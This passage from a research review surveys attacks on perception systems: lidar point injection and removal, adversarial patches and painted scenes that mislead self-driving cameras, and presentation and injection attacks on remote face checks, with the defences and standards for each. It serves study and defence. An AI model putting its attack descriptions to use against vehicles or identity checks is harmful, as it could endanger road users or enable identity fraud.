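Training on fake cars lowered the attack's success only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another, and it made both detectors much worse at finding the hardest real cars. Sun and colleagues also note that standard adversarial training assumes a limit on the size of each change, which doesn't describe what a laser can do.

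### Thousands of points

Sun and colleagues improved the equipment enough to place 200 points within 10°. Later studies adopted 200 as the standard budget, but stronger attacks soon made it outdated. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (*You Can't See Me*, 2022) erased points across 45° by placing false echoes too close to the lidar. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes PLA-LiDAR, an attack that injects thousands of points and can create or hide objects. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) puts PLA-LiDAR's limit at 4,200 points, arranged in any shape.

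In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 points in the shape of a car, a person and written text. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) report in *SLAMSpoof* that this team compromised 99% of the points within 83° and removed almost all points within 80°.

| Attack | Points | Horizontal angle |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | 60 added | 8° |
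| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 200 added | 10° |
| Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022 | up to about 4,000 removed | 45° |
| PLA-LiDAR, 2023 | 4,200 added | – |
| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023 | about 7,000 added | 83° |
| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023 | almost all removed | 80° |

An angle of 83° is less than a quarter of a spinning lidar's 360° view, but it is more than two-thirds of a typical solid-state lidar's field of view and can cover the whole road ahead.

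With thousands of points, the attacker can draw a car and no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector. However, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that drawing chosen shapes was feasible on only one of nine lidars, the older model that nearly all previous studies had used. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so the attacker can't predict them. Flooding still worked on newer models, and could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. On a newer lidar, the attacker may therefore affect a large part of the scene but have little control over what appears there.

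Some newer lidars also mark their pulses to identify their own echoes. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, developed a removal attack that works against such lidars. On three commercial lidars, it erased over 96% of the points in a window 20° wide and 16° high. They also attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, whereas earlier tests on moving vehicles had not exceeded 5 km/h. Flooding succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance. They also injected at least 1,000 points at that speed.

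Like the attacks on image sensors, *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference instead of light to create a false signal. Zhang, Panse and colleagues report that it injected 16,000 points.

### Checking for empty space

Sun and colleagues built a defence, CARLO, that uses the difference between a real car and a fake one made of 200 points. A real car blocks the laser, so the lidar can't detect anything inside or behind it. A sparse fake lets most pulses through, and they reflect off whatever is behind it. CARLO checks every box that the detector reports as a car for signs that pulses passed through.

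The more thorough check divides the box into small cells. If a pulse returned from a certain point, the space between the lidar and that point must be empty. The check then calculates

f = empty cells in the box / all cells in the box

For real cars f is low, and for the fakes it was high, with no overlap between the two groups. But the calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car. A quicker check counts points instead:

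g = points behind the box / all points in the directions the box covers

This takes about 5 milliseconds but misjudges some cars, partly because of points on the ground. CARLO uses g for the clear cases and f for the rest, averaging about 8.5 milliseconds.

CARLO cut the success rate of attacks using 200 false points from over 95% to below 9.5%. The average across all the numbers of false points tested was about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes CARLO rejected were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. A second defence, which retrains the detector to use the view of the scene from the lidar, reduced the average success rate to about 2.3%.

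The researchers also tried an adaptive attack on CARLO, aiming to make the detector draw a smaller box around the fake so that less of the box would be empty. The attack failed, but it could only move and rotate the false points as a group. These results are good evidence that the checks work against an attacker with 200 points.

### When the surrounding points are false or missing

Both checks rely on pulses that pass through or around the suspected car. If the attacker can fill every direction across the car's visible side with false points, no pulse seems to pass through, and f and g look normal. Sun and colleagues concede this and suggest that about 1,500 points might be enough. They suggest that the vehicle should then brake, because software working from the point cloud can't distinguish the fake car from a real one.

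Later attacks created more than 1,500 false points, but that number is not directly comparable with the estimate of 2,000 points for a real car. The estimate comes from a dataset recorded with a 64-beam lidar, while the older lidar on which attackers could produce chosen shapes has 16 beams. A nearby car returns fewer points on the 16-beam lidar, so it is easier to imitate in full.

An attacker might also get a sparse fake object past the checks by erasing the real points behind it. This lowers g directly, and it also lowers f unless the software treats a direction with no echo as empty space. Sun and colleagues did not test adding fake points and erasing real ones together, and an attacker who controls all those directions could just as well draw a complete car.

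CARLO, which was built to stop attackers who add points, doesn't protect against attacks that hide objects. It examines only the boxes that the detector reports, so it can't restore a car that the detector has missed. When Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues erased all of an object's points, their attack succeeded every time with CARLO in place. CARLO even made the attack slightly easier, because a half-erased object looks like a sparse fake and CARLO discards it. The attacker had to erase an average of 3.34° to hide a pedestrian and 8.77° to hide a car without CARLO, but only 2.7° and 7.98° with it.

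An earlier defence against hidden objects looks for shadows, the areas behind an object that the laser can't reach. It caught none of the 80 fully erased objects the researchers tried, because it relies on finding a few remaining points in front of each shadow. The researchers instead look for the empty wedge their attack leaves in the scan, and raise an alarm when no points appear across more than 1°. This caught all 3,000 simulated attacks, with false alarms on 0.02% of ordinary scenes.

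The gap check works only if the attacker leaves the wedge empty. An attacker who can choose distances could fill it with a false wall or a stretch of empty road. Flooding fills it with noise, so detection might depend on whether the software looks for gaps before or after filtering out the noise.

Three systems that combine camera images with lidar were also vulnerable. Erasing 4° of the lidar scan, without attacking the cameras, lowered the share of pedestrians detected from 63–80% to 4% in all three, because these systems need the lidar to locate an object in space.

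### ATLAS: one benchmark, several budgets

Most of these studies tested older detectors that process one scan at a time. Zhang, Panse and colleagues created ATLAS to test newer ones. It simulates attacks on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, in 12 versions with more than 460,000 point clouds in total.

In six versions, the attacker adds a false car made from the recorded points of a real one. The budget is 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points, and the false car either stays at one place on the road or moves with the victim. The simulation follows each laser direction, so false points hide whatever is behind them. In the other six versions, the attacker erases 90% to 100% of the points in a sector between 10° and 60° wide, centred on a real car. The removal rates come from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' measurements. Every drive alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 scheduled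 for attack, and each set of 32 lasts about 3.2 seconds.

An added car counts as a success if the detector draws a box that closely matches it, and a removal counts if no box closely matches the real car. These are the success rates for three of the nine detectors, with the false car fixed to one place on the road:

| Attack | CenterPoint, one scan | CenterPoint, four scans | PTT, 32 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
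| Add 100–200 points | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| Add 300–500 points | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Add 500–1,000 points | 32% | 45% | 50% |
| Remove 97% over 10° | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Remove 100% over 20° | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Remove 99% over 30° | 96% | 83% | 79% |
| Remove 98% over 40° | 95% | 84% | 79% |
| Remove 90% over 50° | 77% | 60% | 51% |
| Remove 90% over 60° | 77% | 59% | 50% |

Beyond 20°, wider removal attacks hide fewer cars because the equipment erases a smaller share of the points as the sector widens. For PTT, even the last 1% of points seems to matter a great deal. Once the sector covers the car, removing points thoroughly matters more than widening the sector further. Some of the hidden cars would probably have gone undetected without an attack, since the detectors also miss cars in ordinary scenes.

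The success rates for added cars are lower than the 80% that Sun and colleagues achieved with 60 points, but this doesn't show that newer detectors are safer. ATLAS puts the false cars 15 to 20 metres away instead of 5 to 8, and requires a closely matching box. Its largest budget is also under a quarter of PLA-LiDAR's.

Using earlier scans helps a detector keep track of a car that suddenly disappears, but it also tends to make the detector more susceptible to false cars. Using four scans instead of one made CenterPoint less vulnerable to attacks that remove cars and more vulnerable to attacks that add them. Across all nine detectors, those most resistant to one kind of attack were usually the least resistant to the other.

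Using earlier scans gives limited protection even against the removal of points. When the attacker erased 40° of the scan, the four-scan CenterPoint missed about 47% of the targeted cars in the first attacked scan and about 90% once all four scans were affected. The miss rate fell to about 15% in the next clean scan, although three of the four scans still had points missing. The detectors rely mainly on the newest scan, so they fail and recover quickly.

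Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors vulnerable to added cars. Developers often paste cars from one recording into another to create more training examples, even where the pasted points are physically impossible. A detector trained this way may learn to accept false cars. To test this, the researchers gave one detector a memory that operates before detection. Removal attacks then succeeded slightly less often, but attacks that add cars usually succeeded more often. The researchers take this as support for their explanation, though training the same detector without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

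### Attacks on the vehicle's position

A vehicle can also use lidar to locate itself by finding the position and angle at which a new scan best matches a map or earlier scans. Attackers can disrupt this without adding or hiding any particular object. Random changes have little effect because the rest of the scene can still be matched, so Nagata and colleagues looked for the points that most affect the result.

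A long, flat wall shows how far away the wall is but not how far along it the vehicle has travelled. SLAMSpoof finds the direction in which the whole scan fixes the position least firmly, v, and the direction in which each single point fixes it most firmly, u. The point's importance is

I = |v · u|

One laser can't reach enough of the important points if they are spread all around the vehicle, but if they are close together, as they often are in open areas, the attacker may be able to erase them or hide them behind a false wall.

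In road tests, the attack caused all three localisation programs to make position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough for a vehicle to touch the lane line on a local road. However, the researchers assumed that the vehicle followed a known route and used only lidar to find its position, without satellite navigation or motion sensors.

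Built-up areas offer less protection against a newer version of the attack. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) change the false shapes over time, which makes the attack effective in cities and indoors. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with one from motion sensors, which the laser doesn't affect. They report that it detects the attacks accurately and reduces the resulting error.

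### Recovering a jammed scene

Flooding can also turn the whole point cloud into noise, which leaves the checks for empty space and missing sectors little to work with. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, recover the scene from data that lidars normally throw away. For each direction, the lidar records how the incoming light varies over time, called the waveform. It then picks out a peak, usually the strongest, and discards the rest. Under attack, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the real echo is often still there. Yoshida and colleagues model the waveform as

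received light = real echoes + attack pulses + noise

Modern lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the active receivers pick up the same attack pulses. The real echoes differ because each laser hits a different part of the scene. Subtracting the shared pattern worked poorly, so the researchers trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each moment in the waveform as background, real echo or attack. The system then removes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the strongest remaining peak.

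The researchers trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a real lidar built with a major supplier. The network recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by jamming when the lidar was stationary and 73% when the lidar was moving.

This is consistent with the rule that no program can tell two identical inputs apart. The attacker controls the point cloud by controlling which peak the lidar selects, but can only add light to the waveform. The method therefore works only if the lidar makes its waveforms available and the real echo remains in them. A laser strong enough to saturate the receiver could erase that echo.

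## Driving: printed patches and replaced road scenes

To mislead a car's camera, an attacker usually has to put something in front of it, so the attack passes through a printer, daylight and a lens before it reaches the model. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller et al., 2024) challenges the common assumption that these steps protect the model because faint noise would not survive them, using one method applied to both whole images and patches.

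### One method under both limits

The model's answer to a printed attack is

y = f( d(x + δ) )

where f is the model, x the original picture, δ the attacker's change, and d everything that the printer, the camera and the cropping software do to the picture. A gradient attack needs to know how a change in δ alters the answer, but nobody has a formula for d. Xu and colleagues therefore print and photograph the picture at every step of the attack and compute the loss from the real photograph. For the gradient, they pretend that printing and photographing only add a constant:

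d(x + δ) ≈ x + δ + C

C is the difference between the photograph and the digital file at that step. This is crude, but brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photograph too, and projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient.

They tested the method on six ImageNet pictures with an office laser printer, a hand-held phone and a standard classifier. The table gives the number of printed pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly:

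| Limit on each pixel | Attack ignores the printer and camera | Attack goes through the printer and camera |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 2/255 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The test was very small. The classifier misclassified one picture before any attack, which left five, and the attack at 4/255 changed the answer on all five. An attack that worked only 55% of the time would do the same in about one such test in 20. Each result also comes from a single photograph, so it doesn't show that the same printout would work from another angle. The classifier's input was only the cropped printout, which on a road would be one patch in a larger scene.

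For patches, the team used CARLA, a driving simulator, and 20 still scenes that each contained a rectangular screen under the attacker's control. The simulator supplied the real picture at each step, with its lighting and any trees or cars in front of the screen. A simple perspective calculation supplied the gradient by showing where each pixel of the patch would land. These are the average precision scores of a Faster R-CNN detector looking for vehicles and pedestrians, with the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 (AP50):

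| Change to the picture on the screen | AP50 |
|---|---|
| None | 43.29% |
| At most 2/255 | 33.20% |
| At most 4/255 | 17.12% |
| At most 8/255 | 4.22% |
| No limit | 0% |
| No limit, but the attack ignores the simulator's rendering | 38.73% |

Capping the magnitude at 8/255 weakened the attack only slightly, but ignoring the rendering weakened it a great deal. A patch with no magnitude cap, designed without accounting for rendering, did less damage than a 2/255 patch designed with rendering in mind. The faint patches roughly obey limits on both magnitude and area, so their success should carry over to an attacker who faces only one of those limits. The match is rough because the cap applies to the picture on the screen, and lighting can change what reaches the camera. The results may not carry over to a moving car, because the scenes were still, and Xu and colleagues leave robustness to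 changing surroundings for later work.

Tests that only imitate the physical world can also exaggerate a patch's effect. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024, *Breaking the Illusion*) printed a patch on ordinary paper, placed it in an indoor scene and changed the colour of the lighting. They then trained a small network to find the digital colour change that best matched the real one. The detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real light and 0.14 in the digital imitation. The digital patch worked at every brightness, but the printed patch stopped working in very bright light.

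### The same patch from other positions

A car's camera views a road sign from many positions as the car approaches. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured what happens to a fixed patch as the view changes. They photograph a real place from many sides and build a 3D model of it from small translucent blobs, a technique known as 3D Gaussian splatting. They optimise a patch for one view, attach it to the object's surface in the model, and render the scene from elsewhere. The result is a set of viewing conditions

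E = { θ ∈ Θ : the attack succeeds under θ }

where each θ combines a camera position, direction and zoom.

To check the renderings, they also printed patches and stuck them on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. They compared the success rate in these photographs with two predictions, one from the 3D model and one from the common shortcut of reshaping the patch digitally and pasting it onto a picture:

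| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
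| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasting overstated the patches' success by only six points on average because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It badly overstated success for close, oblique views and understated it beyond 3 metres. The 3D model came within about five points of the photographs up to 3 metres, but overstated success by 15 to 17 points beyond that. A driver needs to know about signs from much farther away, so the 3D model is least reliable at the distances that matter most on a road. The rows may mix different objects, which might explain why patches seen from over 45° almost never worked within a metre but worked two-thirds of the time at 1 to 3 metres.

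Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes centred on an object and 28 driving scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Targeted attacks on classifiers worked best near the view used to design the patch and became much less successful as the camera moved away from it. In the Waymo scenes, where the goal was to hide traffic signs from a detector, the range of successful views was lopsided because a car passes a sign on one side.

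Patches designed from one view, without any variation, had almost no effect from other views. Varying the patch's angle, size and position during optimisation helped considerably, but varying only blur or image quality did not. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Penalising the patch's magnitude made hardly any difference, which fits the simulator results at 8/255, although a penalty is a looser constraint than a fixed cap.

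### From a fooled model to a moving car

Driving software usually tracks objects from frame to frame. It starts a track only after several consistent detections and drops it only after several misses, which filters out brief errors. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a requirement of at least 98% success over 60 consecutive frames for an attack that targets only the detector. None of the printed patches in Yuan and Zhang's photographs came close to that rate.

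ControlLoc avoids the requirement by attacking object tracking. A patch on the back of the attacker's car makes the detector miss the car's true bounding box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the new box to the same car, calculates that the car is moving sideways, and keeps predicting that movement after the patch has stopped working. In digital tests, the attack took 2.8 frames on average. The attacker can make a parked car seem to enter the lane, so that the victim's car brakes unnecessarily, or make a car ahead seem to leave the lane, so that the victim's car hits it.

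The attack succeeded 98.1% of the time in digital tests on four detectors and four trackers. For the physical test, Ma and colleagues fixed a 29-inch printed square to the back of a sedan and ran the detector and tracker from Baidu's Apollo software on 40 videos. The attack worked in 77.5% of them, with 85% success on a sunny rooftop and 70% inside a parking structure. It requires full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

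Ma and colleagues also ran Apollo's full driving software in a simulator, where 81.3% of 160 attacked runs ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. They fed in false track positions modelled on the physical tests instead of putting the patch in the simulated camera's view, so the 81.3% appears to be the rate after a successful hijack. If the two rates are independent, multiplying them gives about 63% for the whole attack.

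In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving programs that other researchers had entered in a public CARLA competition. They left the programs unmodified for the main tests and assumed that the attacker knew only the camera model. Road patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs.

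In steering attacks on TCP and NEAT, patches changed the path that the camera model planned, but the cars kept to their lanes. Both programs have rules that steer the car towards the next GPS point on the route if the planned path differs too much from it. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the patch forced the car out of its lane. NEAT still made the correct turn without its rules, probably because of its controller, which converts a planned path into steering commands.

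Wong and colleagues also bypassed the camera model and fixed its output at a constant left turn. The cars left their lanes only when the rules were turned off. An attacker who controls every pixel can only choose the camera model's output, so even full control of the image would have failed if it produced a constant left turn. A different sequence of outputs might stay within what the rules allow. For TCP, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. The team tested the patches at only two of those locations and turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches.

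A later attack did steer TCP off its route. In *JackZebra*, the system described by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, the attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. The screen can show five patches, each designed to produce a steering angle between 18° left and 18° right. A rear-facing camera watches the victim, and the system computes the correction it wants:

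Δφ = −k₁·l − k₂·Δθ

Here l is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's chosen route, Δθ is the error in its direction, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed weights. The screen then shows the patch closest to that correction. The attack diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, both with TCP and with SimLingo, a vision-language-action model.

Sun, Li and colleagues used a different version of TCP and a newer simulator, and they do not discuss the GPS rules. Their patches adapted to the car's movements and were designed to cause modest turns, while Wong and colleagues' patches were fixed. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. The simulated results also include no comparison with a lead car with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from following another vehicle.

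The patches themselves come from a contest between the two kinds of attacker:

min over δ of max over δ_b, δ_s of L( y\*, f( (V + δ_b)⊙(1−m) + δ⊙m, S + δ_s ) )

V is the camera image, S is the other inputs, such as GPS, m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch, and y\* is the path the attacker wants. The patch δ is not limited to small changes. δ_b and δ_s are bounded changes to everything else, meant to weaken the patch's effect, as the added noise did for the robot patches.

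The attack failed in three of 14 weather and lighting conditions because of heavy rain and a low sun. A defence that smooths regions with unusually sharp detail reduced the attack's success on short routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but in four of the five failed attacks the victim still covered at least 98% of the attacker's route. The physical test used toy-sized cars indoors with a phone as the screen. The patches could turn the victim left and right on command, but the victim had no planned route to be diverted from.

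### Replacing the view ahead

An attacker can skip the optimisation and show the camera a picture of something that isn't there. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian, which they called a phantom, onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because the model is correctly recognising a picture of a person. A projector can only add light, so the attack works best in the dark.

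In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put a wall across a road and had it painted to look like the road continuing ahead. According to ZME Science, a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall at 40 miles an hour, while a second vehicle with lidar stopped in time. Rivard's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (2025) identifies the second vehicle as a Lexus RX specially fitted with lidar, and reports that the Tesla avoided both a standing and a moving pedestrian dummy. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) adds that the camera system also missed obstacles in fog and heavy rain.

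ArenaEV's *Tesla Autopilot tricked by painted wall, exposing camera-only limits* calls the painted-wall test "far from being scientific", which is fair. The two vehicles differed in more than their sensors, and the result applies to one version of Tesla's software; later versions may behave differently. The test is still good evidence that an attack can work on a commercial car without access to its perception model.

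The painting is a patch that covers the whole wall, so it hides the wall almost as well as control of the entire image would. Masking out the wall would not help, because the rest of the image doesn't show whether the road is blocked.

The painting matches the real scene from only one position. Suppose it looks right from 60 metres away and includes a tree that should stand 60 metres behind the wall. After the car drives 30 metres, a real tree would look 1.33 times as large (120/90), but the painted one looks twice as large (60/30). At 40 miles an hour, the car covers that distance in about 1.7 seconds. A program that compared frames could in principle use the difference to detect the wall, even if no single frame revealed it.

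### How errors spread, and what a second sensor adds

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how an error in a sensor reading can end in a crash. They draw each attack as a graph that begins with a physical act, such as sticking up a patch, passes through errors in detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and ends in an effect such as braking. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. These conditions depend mainly on how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many frames it lasts and how close to the car it appears.

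Some stages make errors worse. Tracking can turn an error that appears in only some frames into a lasting one, as in the ControlLoc attack. Prediction can turn a false car at medium distance into an expected collision, so a lidar spoofer may be able to trigger hard braking without placing points close to the victim, where spoofing is hardest. Other stages remove errors. Apollo smooths the paths of the objects it tracks and makes no prediction for an object that is moving too slowly. A misread road sign, as in the sticker attacks, may have no effect if the sign is on the car's map.

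The review leaves out driving programs built around a single end-to-end model, so its graphs do not directly describe systems like TCP. But the GPS rules that overrode TCP's camera model work in the same way, by stopping an error between planning and steering.

A second sensor helps when the attacker cannot reach it. For a car with a camera and a lidar, the two sensors would report roughly the following:

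| Attack | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that shifts a car's box | Car in the wrong place | Car in its true place |
| Projected pedestrian | Pedestrian | Empty road |
| Painted wall | Open road | Solid surface |
| Complete takeover of the camera | Anything the attacker chooses | The real scene |
| False lidar points | The real scene | False object |

Lidar readings are the same whether the attacker controls a patch or every pixel of the camera image, because neither attack affects the laser. But when the camera and lidar disagree, the software needs a rule for which to use. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor detects, it stops for a wall painted to look like open road, but also for a projected image of a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, it ignores the projection but drives into the wall. Adding a sensor therefore makes it easier to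 protect against one of these kinds of attack than against both.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been evaluated with several sensors combined. Some attackers can defeat the combination by building objects that fool both camera and lidar, or by attacking the sensor that the software relies on more. The attacks that hid pedestrians by erasing lidar points used the second method.

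A second sensor can also mislead the system when its data arrive late, so an attacker who can delay the data does not need to control their content. In a small demonstration, Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second on recorded drives, and a widely used camera-and-lidar detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

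## Remote face checks: images shown to the camera and video fed in behind it

In a remote identity check, the camera belongs to the person whose identity is in doubt, so an attacker may be able to control everything the software receives. Someone opening a bank account online, for example, films their face with their own phone or computer. The bank's software has to compare the face with the photo on an identity document and decide whether a live person is in front of the camera. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) lists government identity schemes, banks, insurers and health services among the users of such checks.

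### Three grades of attacker

The most limited attacker alters only part of a face, for example with makeup or the adversarial eyeglass frames that fooled face-recognition networks. This is close to a patch attack, since the rest of the face and the room behind it stay real.

Other attackers fill the camera's view with a print, a screen or a mask. Showing the camera something meant to deceive it is called a presentation attack, a category that also includes attacks using makeup or glasses. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) describes photographs with holes cut for the eyes and mouth, so that the attacker's own blinking shows through, and photographs stuck to a T-shirt or plastic bag so that they bend a little like a face. A tablet held up to the lens can change every pixel greatly, but the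 screen, the light in the room and the lens still affect the image the camera records.

An injection attacker replaces the camera's video before it reaches the face check, either by getting the computer to accept software as a camera or by swapping the images on their way from a real one. This gives the attacker complete control over the video the face check receives. The injected video can be a recording of the victim, a live face swap that puts the victim's face over the attacker's, or a synthetic face.

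In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024), Xu, Zhao and colleagues also list injected video with adversarial noise, but they rate it unlikely because the attacker needs to query the detector.

### What gives a fake away

Detectors of presentation attacks look for traces of the object in front of the lens:

- Texture: printing or re-filming a face loses fine detail, and filming a screen can leave ripples where its pixel grid interferes with the camera's.
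- Reflection: paper, glass and silicone absorb and scatter light differently from skin.
- Depth: a print or screen is flat, which a 3D camera can measure directly and an ordinary one can estimate from movement.
- Motion: on a hand-held screen, the face and the background behind it move together, while a real head moves independently of the room.
- Pulse: blood flow changes the colour of skin slightly with each heartbeat, which a mask doesn't reproduce.

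Each detector handles some fakes badly. Depth checks do little against a well-made 3D mask, and blinking doesn't prove that a live person is present when the attacker plays a video.

Injected video need not show any of these traces because nobody has filmed a print or a screen. If the attacker has a good recording of the victim's face, the skin, depth, movement and pulse in it are all real. If the recording shows the victim passing a previous check, then, as in the earlier case of identical inputs, a detector that judges only the images can't reject it without also rejecting the victim, unless it can match the video to one it received before.

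Face swaps and synthetic faces may contain flaws left by the software that makes them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) say that presentation-attack detection gives some protection against injection, because the forged video has to get past the detector too, but that it does not cover every case.

### Attacks accepted and genuine users refused

Tests of these detectors report two error rates:

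APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks presented

BPCER = genuine users refused as attackers / all genuine attempts

APCER is the attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so either figure means little without the other.

An average over many kinds of attack can also mislead. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for these tests, gives the example of two systems tested on ten kinds of fake, 100 times per kind. The first catches 90% of the attacks overall but misses every fake of the tenth kind. The second catches 85% of each kind. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because anyone who discovers the tenth kind gets in every time. Testers therefore have to assess each kind separately and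 cannot assume that an error rate measured with one set of fakes applies to another.

A more limited attacker, such as one who uses makeup instead of a mask, is not always easier to catch. According to ISO/IEC's *Detekce biometrického prezentačního útoku* (2024), the Czech edition of the standard, a detector designed to recognise artificial features is unlikely to catch altered ones. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting makeup, because texture or colour may reveal it, but not about detecting plastic surgery, because the face is still real.

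A detector's error rate can rise several times over even when it is only tested on a new collection of prints and screens. Xu and colleagues compiled published results for two detectors from 2022, PatchNet and TransFAS. When researchers trained and tested them on OULU-NPU, a set of phone videos, the average of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates was at most 2.9%. When they trained them on three other datasets, the error on OULU-NPU was 11.8% for PatchNet and 15.5% for TransFAS. Across 20 methods tested on unfamiliar datasets, average errors ranged from 3.0% to 15.6%.

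### Separate rules for the lens and the data stream

The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only attacks presented to the capture device. CEN, the European standards committee, published a specification for injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024). It defines an injection attack as replacing the sample from the capture device with another before the system extracts its features. The specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years.

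An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. In February 2026, one specialist expected it to take almost two more years, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*.

| | Presentation attacks | Injection attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test standard | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | CEN/TS 18099, with ISO/IEC 25456 in draft |
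| Result for attacks | An error rate for each kind of fake | Pass or fail, with successful attacks rated by effort |
| Result for genuine users | Share refused | Share refused |
| NIST's limit on attacks accepted | Below 7% | None |

Carta explains that testers using the European method try to get one attack through and then reproduce it. If they succeed, they rate how hard it was. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the method's successor, gives details that may change. Testers add up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product and similar factors. An attack that a layperson can devise in under an hour gets no points for time or expertise. Attacks that score above the level of the evaluation do not count against the product. At the highest level, testers use at least 15 kinds of forged media and three ways of injecting them, and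 spend at least 30 person-days.

Counting reproduced successes makes more sense for injection than for masks, because a mask's results vary with angle and light, while an attacker can send the same file repeatedly. But a pass shows only that one team found no sufficiently easy attack in the time it had. Like robust accuracy, it can only overstate how safe the system is. A pass also can't be compared with an APCER, so a product certified under both standards has no common scale for its vulnerability to the two kinds of attack.

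NIST's guidelines apply both approaches to providers who check identities for US government services. For presentation attacks, the provider must keep the impostor attack presentation accept rate below 7%, measured under the ISO/IEC standard. This rate is the share of attacks that get through the whole system, so a successful fake has to match the victim's face as well as pass as a live person. At 7% per try, an impostor with ten independent tries would have about a 52% chance of getting in at least once, so the limit offers little protection unless the provider also restricts repeated attempts.

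To counter injected video, NIST requires providers to look for signs that the video does not come from a genuine sensor, such as a virtual camera or a modified phone, and to analyse all submitted media for forgery. Providers must measure how often their automated analysis misses the forgeries it is tested on and disclose the figures on request to the agencies that rely on them, but NIST sets no maximum miss rate.

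### Detecting a virtual camera

One way to catch an injection attacker is to examine the camera instead of the face. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to checks that run in a web browser. The researchers work for Verigram, which sells identity checks, but their results are not flattering.

A web page can request changes to a camera's picture height or frame rate. The team's program sends a series of these requests, including strange ones such as a height of 11 or 10,001 pixels. It records the change the camera reports, the actual change and the time taken. A physical camera must reconfigure its hardware, which usually takes time, while a virtual camera only changes software settings. In one pair of sessions, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of six requests. The virtual camera also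 had a lower maximum resolution, 640×360 pixels compared with 1920×1080.

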